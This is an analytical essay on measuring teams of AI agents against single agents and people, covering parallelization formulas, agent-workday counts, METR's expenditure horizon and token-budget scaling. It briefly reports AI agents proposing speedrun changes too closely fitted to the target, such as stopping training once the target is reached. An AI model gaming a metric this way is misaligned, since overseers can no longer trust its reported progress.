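The evidence on the best team size is thin. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents on application-building tasks. But total token use kept rising as teams grew beyond that size, so a team of eight does not necessarily use the fewest tokens overall. Adding agents can also worsen group outcomes when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four simulated settings, one agent serving everyone produced better group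 outcomes than one agent per user, and some teams stalled as they grew.

### Sharing findings against keeping the best run

A team can benefit from working together without dividing the task. In Park, Kontonis and colleagues' *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), identical agents pursue the same goal and post their findings to a shared log, with no lead and no assigned roles. The experiment compares k of these agents with the best of k agents working independently.

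An invented example shows why sharing can help so much. Suppose a game has eight levels, and an agent has an even chance of clearing each. One agent clears all eight 0.4% of the time, and at least one of five independent agents does so 1.9% of the time. Now suppose that when any of the five clears a level, the others immediately learn how. The group then passes each level unless all five fail, so it has a 97% chance per level and a 78% chance of finishing the game. Matching that would take about 380 independent agents. Sharing doesn't shorten the sequence, because the group must still clear all eight levels in order.

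Park and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must work out for themselves. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games. Three communicating agents finished 4.6% of games on average, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents, and it took 13 independent agents to match them. Five communicating agents finished 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, and it took 33 independent agents to match them.

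Communication used tokens, and by the end the teams had generated nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents. But the larger groups of independent agents that matched the teams' results needed 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams. With small budgets, up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the independent agents did better.

The gain in finished games came from only four of the 25. On one of them, all 64 single attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. A single agent that succeeds about 4.6% of the time could still fail 64 times in a row, but at that rate the best of five would succeed only 21% of the time. This is good evidence that the team could do something that best-of-five could not.

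Copies seem to benefit from sharing only when they have a clear measure of progress, such as completing a level. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents get no reliable signal of which partial solution is better, two communicating agents did better than one but no better than the best of two independent runs.

A large lead can be hard to interpret when the scope of the work differs. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a forum. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a user who wanted to find as many as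 possible would have reason to run both.

### Do more copies solve harder problems?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents are more useful for speed than for solving harder problems. Naam thinks the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. The main evidence is a chart of results with up to 100 parallel agents. The measured curves rise far more slowly than those assumed in studies that predict an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Naam also cites OpenAI's research staff, whose token use per person rose 124-fold while experiments per person rose only 1.6-fold.

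The staff figures are weak evidence about teams, because the tokens may have gone to longer reasoning or other work, and the number of experiments may depend on the available hardware. The curves are more direct evidence. But in the version that extends to a billion agents, Naam scales each curve so that the gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, which shows clearly how fast the gains fade but not how large the first gain was. That version also extends the curves from 100 agents to a billion, and Naam acknowledges having less experimental data than one would like.

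Vals AI's result for GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort fits Naam's view, since the team finished 28% sooner without a significant gain in score. The ARC-AGI-3 result goes against it, at least for small teams. Even on that benchmark, though, a better model helps more than a team. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed on it easily. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect the limit on useful agents to rise, because it treats the means of dividing and combining work as a technology that can improve and so let a project use more of them.

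Under a time limit, speed and ability are hard to separate. In the ten-part example, two copies can finish within five elapsed hours but one cannot, even though each copy is no more capable than it was alone. In a comparison that holds elapsed time equal, the team will therefore appear to solve a harder task than one copy can.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the most striking case of a large team solving a hard problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit, and OpenAI's system proved that it can.

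On September 1, OpenAI gave groups of agents every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. Some groups worked on versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would rule out a singularity, and others on versions that would establish one. Nearly 100 agents then took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. In response, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours.

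The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages across 10,000 agents, or 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. If all the agents had run for the full 88 hours, one copy working at the same speed would have needed a century to do the same amount of work. Nobody can run that control experiment, so the result cannot show whether a single copy with unlimited time would have found the proof. It does show that the longest chain of steps from what mathematicians already knew to the proof fitted into 88 hours.

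This case has no equivalent human attempt to compare with the agents' run. No group of mathematicians worked on the problem for 88 hours under the same conditions, and nobody knows how many hours people spent on it over 90 years. The agents could draw on much of that earlier work because they had access to a stored copy of the internet. They also had help during the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, so people contributed to the solution by choosing where to direct the agents.

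OpenAI also tried several problems and moved its agents to the one that looked most promising, which raises the chance of having a success to report. The 100-agent result isn't a test of a smaller team, because those agents solved a different problem. OpenAI executives described the cost as "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

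The closest thing to a human baseline is the work of Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They solved another version of the problem without viscosity at about the same time. But their problem differed from the one the 10,000 agents solved, and they too had used AI products, including OpenAI's.

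## How many extra workers equal one faster worker

Adding up labor-hours treats eight workers for one hour as equal to one worker for eight hours, which is right only if the work divides perfectly. Researchers correct for this with two standard formulas, both of which convert a number of workers into the speed of a single worker who would finish at the same time.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps less than one might hope, because part of most programs has to run in order. If N workers can divide a share f of the work, and only one worker at a time can do the rest, then

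speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/N).

The denominator is the time the team needs, as a fraction of the time one worker needs alone. With f = 0.9, a tenth of the work still takes 0.1, and sixteen workers cut the time for the rest from 0.9 to about 0.056. The total is 0.156, so the speedup is 6.4. A thousand workers give a speedup of 9.9, and adding more can't raise it above 10.

Sixteen copies working for half an hour put in eight agent-hours. If f is 0.9, they get only as far as one copy would in 3.2 hours. Sixteen copies working for eight hours put in 128 agent-hours and get as far as one copy would in 51 hours.

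In the formula, everyone else waits while one worker does the undivided part. In the earlier example of ten one-hour parts, four of them in a chain, f is 0.6, and three copies would take six hours by Amdahl's law. They can finish in four if one copy works through the chain while the other two do the other six parts. The maximum speedup is 2.5 either way, but three copies are enough to reach it when the work overlaps.

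The same formula works for a single faster worker if f is the share of the time the extra speed affects. The earlier agent generated text 14 times as fast but spent half its run waiting for a training job, so f is 0.5 and the speedup is only 1.9. The "one faster worker" in these conversions therefore has to get through everything faster, including the waits.

### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually use a simpler rule, in which N workers equal one worker who is N^λ times as fast. The parallelization exponent λ normally lies between 0, where extra workers add nothing, and 1, where the work divides perfectly.

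| Workers | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.55 | λ = 0.7 | Amdahl's law, f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 16 | 45 | 126 | 9.9 |

With a fixed exponent λ, every doubling of the workforce multiplies speed by 2^λ. At λ = 0.4 that factor is 1.32, whether the team grows from one worker to two or from 500 to 1,000. Under Amdahl's law with f = 0.9, going from one worker to two multiplies speed by 1.82, but going from 500 to 1,000 adds less than 1%.

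The exponent λ depends on the task as well as the workers. If success is equally likely in every minute of work, whatever came before, sixteen independent runs are exactly as good as one run sixteen times as fast, so λ is 1. If the task is a single chain of steps, λ is 0. A value measured on one kind of work may therefore be badly wrong for another.

The exponent λ also affects how far extra copies move the crossing point. The earlier formula moved it from T* to T* × s^(a/(b − a)), which assumes that an hour from each of the s copies is equally useful. If the AI's score instead depends on how far the copies get as a team on one continuous piece of work, s^λ replaces s. When people gain twice as much per doubling of time as the AI does, sixteen copies move a five-hour crossing point to 80 hours under the earlier formula, but only to about 15 hours at λ = 0.4.

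### Where the values come from

In growth economics, the exponent appears in a well-known 1995 model by Charles Jones, where

rate of new discoveries = δ · L^λ · A^φ.

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the current level of technology and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. φ is above 0 if past discoveries make new ones easier, and below 0 if they make new ones harder.

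Historical data can't easily separate λ from φ. If the number of researchers grows steadily at a rate n, technology in this model eventually grows at λn/(1 − φ). Suppose researchers increase by 4% a year and technology improves by 2%. Then λ/(1 − φ) must be 0.5, which fits both λ = 1 with φ = −1 and λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.2. Parallel work carries no penalty and discoveries get harder in the first case, while parallel work is very inefficient and discoveries get easier in the second.

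Software engineering gives a reason to expect λ to be below 1, but no dependable estimate of it. Frederick Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, observed in the 1970s that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because they all have to communicate. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people, from 120 pairs among 16 people to 499,500 among 1,000.

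Forecasters of AI progress have used exponents from about 0.2 to 0.7. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, used 0.7 for a company growing from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 for one growing from 4,000 to 200,000. In the comments, Greenblatt called 0.4 about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering, but named none. That is thin support, given how much the exponent affects the result. A thousand workers equal one worker who is 16 times faster if the exponent is 0.4, and 126 times faster if it is 0.7.

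The answer also depends heavily on the range of team sizes to which the exponent is applied. If λ = 0.4 held down to a single worker, a laboratory of 1,000 researchers would achieve no more than one average member working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. For growth from 100 researchers to 1,000, the same exponent gives a speedup of 2.5, which is much more plausible. Most equal-time comparisons start from one worker, so an exponent chosen to fit growth in a large organisation may be too low for them.

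The team experiments are only rough evidence about AI copies. In Vals AI's tests, a GPT-6 Sol team of up to six agents at maximum effort finished 1.4 times as fast as a single agent. That implies an exponent of about 0.18 if all six agents worked throughout, and a higher exponent if they didn't. The Claude Opus 5.5 teams took longer than single agents, which would make the exponent negative. A lead agent that planned better could change both results.

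### The slow corporations

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote most of *Slow corporations*. The essay asks how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. Greenblatt approaches this backwards, by first asking how much slower research would go with less labor. The essay compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
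|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that hired rapidly | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. It gets 50 years because each copy would experience that much time in one calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three in the copies' speed.

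Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to need at most a tenth of its year, about five weeks, to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, with an even larger increase in staff. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped should therefore expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

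The essay describes hypothetical aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose researchers are only as good as the median human researcher. To them, NormalCorp would seem as fantastic as AutomatedCorp seems to people. They would be wrong to conclude that NormalCorp could not be much faster than their own companies. People who claim that AutomatedCorp could not be much faster than NormalCorp need a reason to think that returns to labor start to vanish at roughly the human level.

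Apart from quality, the two steps change effective labor by fairly similar amounts. Under the essay's exponents, SlowCorp's smaller staff reduces its effective labor by a factor of 5^0.7, or 3.1, and AutomatedCorp's larger staff increases its effective labor by a factor of 50^0.3, or 3.2. Each step also changes the available time 50-fold, so effective labor falls 154-fold in one and rises 162-fold in the other. A guess that 162 times the labor would produce 20 times the progress already allows for severe bottlenecks elsewhere.

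Nearly all of that labor comes from speed. AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in time counts in full, while its 50-fold increase in staff counts as roughly a threefold increase in speed. One commenter objected that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them would grow faster than their number. The commenter thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that at λ = 0.4, 50 times the workers would still equal a fivefold increase in speed, in addition to the 50-fold increase from each copy running faster. The argument would therefore hold even with a very low exponent, but we can learn little from it about what many copies at ordinary speed could do.

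Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and no good way to use them. AI companies have built their methods around the present ratio of researchers to chips, and a normal training run for a large model takes longer than SlowCorp's one week. SlowCorp would therefore be slowed both by having less labor and by using methods that don't suit its resources. AutomatedCorp reverses only the labor shortage, because mismatched methods slow a company down whichever way the ratio changes. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp from a world where researchers had always worked under those limits, but the commenter couldn't guess how fast that world would progress.

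This is a serious problem because the argument's only evidence for the size of the speedup is the size of the slowdown. If half of SlowCorp's handicap comes from unsuitable methods, readers who find the handicap crippling have learned much less about AutomatedCorp than they think. Greenblatt does ask readers to ignore some of these difficulties, such as the time a training run needs, and suggests imagining chips that are 50 times faster. But one reader who tried this also had to imagine faster networks, deliveries and data collection, and still couldn't set the intuition aside.

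A third criticism concerned the structure of research. One commenter suspected that the hardest problems require noticing that the whole framing is wrong. If AI systems can't speed up that step, Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up all the others. Another commenter suggested replacing the "warring intuitions" with simple models of which discoveries depend on which. Extra workers would help more if the tree of discoveries were wide than if it were deep and narrow, because a narrow tree would leave many of them waiting for earlier results. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much beyond studying how parallel AI research already is and what economists typically find. The models would at least make the disagreement explicit, but their results would depend on the tree someone assumed, and nobody knows how future discoveries will depend on one another.

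### A ceiling on useful workers

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that any fixed exponent overstates the gains from adding workers. He accepts that λ below 1 makes each additional worker less useful. But N^λ still grows without limit, which implies that enough workers could speed up a project by any amount.

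Trammell's example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. If one engineer could do it in a year, doing it in ten minutes would require a speedup of about 53,000. At λ = 0.4, the formula implies that roughly 600 billion engineers would achieve this, so it must leave something out.

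Trammell adds a limit. Let R be the amount of research labor available, and let P be the amount that current methods can divide, coordinate and put back together. Then

effective research input = the smaller of R and P.

If P is equivalent to 1,000 workers, a team of 10,000 gets no more done than a team of 1,000. The longest chain of steps limits a single task in a similar way, but P can rise. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes software for running agent teams.

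For most of history, in Trammell's view, these methods improved quickly enough that the shortage of researchers mattered more. Automated research could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the methods for using them. What happens then depends on how fast P grows:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result of automating research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
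| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Forecasters often compare how fast AI algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms have improved more slowly than effort has grown, neither the usual models nor Trammell's predicts runaway progress from a fixed supply of computing. If algorithms have improved faster, the usual models do predict it, but the result in Trammell's model also depends on how fast P grows, which nobody has measured well.

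No company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best, which would be best-of-k on an enormous scale. Trammell illustrates this with a model of 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit. The model has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and with today's technology the hardware needed to store them all would be far larger than the observable universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

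AI copies have advantages over people here because they can start with the same weights and background information, and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies also share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

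The argument that some ceiling exists at any given moment is convincing, but how high it is matters more in practice. Trammell proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT (a small, freely available program for training language models) train more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. They could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools changed that size.

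Starting every group from the same code would avoid much of the problem with historical data, where research effort rose while discoveries may have been getting harder. Some of the problem would remain, because a larger group would reach harder improvements sooner. An experimenter could also set a target and record how long each group took to reach it, which would measure the speedup directly.

A test would need large groups of agents to show whether adding more keeps reducing the time or approaches a limit. Suppose one agent reaches the target in 100 hours and sixteen agents reach it in 33. A fixed exponent of 0.4 and Amdahl's law with f at about 0.71 both fit this result, so a test that stopped at sixteen agents could not distinguish them. For 256 agents, the exponent predicts 11 hours and Amdahl's law predicts 29, which is already close to its minimum of 28.5.

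### What OpenAI's agent-workdays count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agent-workdays are the agents' total running time divided by eight hours. Before June, there had been fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, and warns that it doesn't mean one AI did more than three days of human research in a day.

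Total runtime doesn't measure how much useful work agents do. An agent that spends four hours on a failed approach adds half a workday to the total, and so do four copies that each spend an hour writing the same program, while an agent that solves a problem in six minutes adds almost nothing. Longer runtime alone therefore can't establish that research is going faster, although Fortune (2026) included the 3.1 figure among "striking details" of how AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures like this one.

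If every agent-workday were as good as a researcher's workday, OpenAI would have 4.1 workdays of labor for every one it had before, but research would go only 1.8 times as fast at λ = 0.4, or 2.2 times as fast at λ = 0.55. These figures show only how much the parallelization penalty reduces the gain from the extra labor. They aren't estimates of OpenAI's actual speedup, because an agent-hour could be worth much more or much less than a human hour.

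The figure is also a total for the whole organisation, and individual use varies widely. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing for agents per day at public prices, while one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure and manage projects as researchers.

Agents also need supervision, which takes human time. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the tasks researchers gave to agents succeeded. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. If an agent can do a task that would take a researcher six hours with one hour of the researcher's attention, the researcher can complete at most six times as many tasks as before, however fast the agent is and however many copies are available. If each task needs two hours of attention, the limit is three times. OpenAI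 similarly predicts that, across its research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

Agents have since needed less help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that by October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 13% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. It puts agent runtime in October at 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. If that is comparable with the August figure, agent time rose by 84% in about two months. At λ = 0.4 and with equally useful hours, that increase would have sped up research by only 22%.

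In a survey in the same OpenAI report, the median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the full team without them, the agents multiply the team's speed by 1/0.6^λ. That is 1.67 if work divides perfectly (λ = 1), but only 1.23 at λ = 0.4, because losing colleagues slows a team less when extra workers add little. These answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, so they are weak evidence of how much faster anyone works with agents.

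METR has tried to measure the acceleration itself at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that the company's scores on benchmarks with well-specified tasks were rising 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a rate of improvement tells readers much more of what they want to know than a count of agent-workdays does, and measuring it doesn't require choosing a value for λ.

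## Matching compute and money instead of hours

An agent-workday measures an agent's time, but not what that time cost or how much hardware the agent used. An experimenter who cares about cost or hardware can hold compute equal instead. This is straightforward when both set-ups use the same model. One copy processing 10 million tokens does roughly as much calculation as ten copies processing 1 million tokens each, however long each set-up takes.

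*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The figures below are averages over six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | At least one of ten short runs | Total at which ten runs pull ahead |
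|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

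On the first two benchmarks, the model only has to write an answer, so even a short run can finish. On the other three, the agent works with files and programs, and ten short runs do worse than one long run until the total budget is large. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored lower on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one, although this test used only twelve problems.

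The scores for ten runs are pass@10, so they assume a perfect scorer. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed long runs as if each had stopped at its share of the budget, rather than launching new short ones. An agent that knew it had few tokens might have used them differently. METR raises this general problem in a note on capability metrics and recommends telling both agents and people their budget in advance.

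Equal-compute comparisons can't include people, because human thinking can't be expressed in tokens or GPU-hours. According to METR's note, comparing an agent's spending with a person's requires a common unit, such as dollars.

### Hardware for experiments

An AI research agent needs compute to run the model and to run its experiments, such as training a small network. A human researcher needs compute only for experiments, so a study comparing the two can give both sides the same amount of experiment compute. If each of sixteen AI copies gets its own GPU for experiments, the AI side has sixteen times the experiment compute of a person with one GPU, even when both work for the same eight hours.

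Suppose each experiment takes 50 minutes on one GPU. Between experiments, an agent needs 10 minutes to read the results and write the next script, while a person needs 70 minutes. In eight hours they finish:

| Workers | GPUs | Experiments finished |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 4 |
| One copy | 1 | 8 |
| Two copies | 1 | 9 |
| Sixteen copies | 1 | 9 |
| Sixteen copies | 16 | 128 |

With one GPU on each side, the agent finishes twice as many experiments as the person. A second copy adds one more experiment by using the GPU while the first copy is writing. The GPU is then busy from the tenth minute on, so further copies only wait for it. If sixteen copies take turns, seven of them end the day without a finished experiment.

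With sixteen GPUs, the copies finish 32 times as many experiments as the person. A factor of 2 comes from their faster preparation and a factor of 16 from the extra copies with their own hardware. But a person with sixteen GPUs could run sixteen variations of each experiment at once and finish 64 in total. The person may learn less from sixteen variations of one idea than from sixteen different ideas, but much of the copies' lead would disappear.

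In general, if N copies share G GPUs, each experiment takes e hours and preparing one takes q hours, then

experiments per hour ≤ min(N/(q + e), G/e).

Extra copies stop helping once N reaches about G(q + e)/e, which is 1.2 in this example. If preparation took 50 minutes and the experiment 10, one GPU could keep six copies busy. Copies in the queue may still be useful if they propose experiments and can tell which one should run next.

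### METR's expenditure horizon

Money combines wages, tokens and experiment hardware in one total. METR (2026) used it to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the largest common spending at which the agent still matches people:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}.

Here s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, s_H(x) is the human score for the same amount, and "sup" means the upper limit of the set. If the agent leads at small budgets and people lead at large ones, as on RE-Bench in 2024, the horizon is the budget in dollars at which their scores are equal.

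Parallel runs need no separate rule when the comparison is by cost. METR's note on metrics treats best-of-n as one strategy for getting a good score out of an agent, so if one run costs $500, the best of eight goes at $4,000 on the agent's curve of score against cost. The plotted cost also has to include the cost of any experiments.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR had six models start from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and try to improve it. Each model had one run, limited to five days and $10,000 in model and GPU charges, and could use 32 H100s for experiments. METR then retimed each claimed improvement more than 40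 times to filter out lucky measurements.

For the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated that these took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. An AI judge also estimated the effort behind every contribution from its code and discussion. After METR corrected for the judge's tendency to underestimate, the figure was about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that costs about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

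This human figure is uncertain and probably too low. It relies on a few people's memories of volunteer work and leaves out the research behind ideas they borrowed. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation during the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours reported in the interviews for work on a record itself.

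METR also left out the contributors' GPU costs, but this matters less. The two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each and set 25 records between them. That is roughly $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labor. They usually worked on a single GPU, and one said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". In most runs, the agents spent 70% to 90% of their money on experiments.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and its full run made training about 1.5% faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labor would have made it 4% faster.

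METR thinks a more efficient set-up would lower the agents' costs a lot but hardly change their horizons. This is plausible for Opus 4.8, which had gained about 1.3% by the time it had spent $3,300 and gained only about 0.2 percentage points more in the rest of the run. Because its curve is so flat, reaching the same improvements for less money would barely move the point where the human line overtakes it.

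The assumed cost of human progress matters much more:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 horizon | GPT-5.5 horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost four times as much as METR assumed, both horizons grow about fourfold. But if people cost $1,000 per 1% instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 27 times shorter and falls below GPT-5.5's. The horizons are therefore good evidence that these agents could contribute only a little on their own, but the exact dollar figures are not very reliable. The $14,400 figure exceeds METR's stated limit of $10,000 per run, so it probably relies on an extrapolation.

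Some of the measured improvement also had little practical use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but estimated that these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer rejected others, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target, because they were too closely fitted to that target.

Running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if one run beats a person at $1,000. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, a second robot will find them already bare. GPT-5.5's run is consistent with this model, since the agent tried about 650 variations that mostly adjusted the same few settings. For the same reason, an agent will look worse if earlier agents have already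 worked on the problem, and METR's starting point already included at least one AI-generated improvement.

### When the horizon fails

The horizon has no finite value if the agent leads at every budget, and it is zero if people lead at every budget, however small their lead. For cases where the agent always leads, METR suggests in its note comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score. If people need $1,000 to reach that score and the agent needs $50, people cost 20 times as much.

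The horizon is also unstable when the two curves rise at similar rates. Suppose people gain 1% per $2,500, while an agent quickly gains 0.2% at almost no cost and then gains 1% per $2,600. People overtake the agent at $13,000. If the agent instead needed $2,550 per 1%, a 2% saving, its horizon would nearly double to $25,500.

METR's results are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The company Prime Intellect later ran these models on a different NanoGPT speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The starting solution needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test, closed 39%, and GPT-5.5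 closed 8%.

These are each model's best results, from 153 runs in total, so they are better than a typical run's. Converting them into expenditure horizons would also require knowing what the runs and the human record cost. Even so, the improvement is large enough that METR's $3,300 probably understates what current agents can do.

The time allowed also changed the order of the models. After 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had got down to 3,100 steps and Kimi K3 to 3,125. By the end of their runs, which lasted about three and a half days each, Kimi K3 was ahead, with 2,930 steps to Sol Pro's 3,058.

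### How scores rise with token budgets

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

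AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token limit can affect a time horizon. On narrow hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. In a larger exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Fifty million tokens can cost far less than the human work. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, 14 hours of human work costs $2,100. In the March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Even at $60 a run, $2,100 would pay for 35 runs. This comparison is rough, because the tests used different models and prices change, but it shows how far below an equal-money budget a token limit can be.

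More tokens help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published token budgets with much larger ones. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, and going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. HealthBench scores rose just as little with a far larger increase in tokens, even though they rose the most with ten separate runs.

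The result of an equal-token comparison between models therefore depends on the token budget. Newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so a small budget can hide much of their advantage over older ones. One recent model's horizon on AISI's hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. Equal tokens also don't mean equal compute, since a larger model does more calculation for each token.

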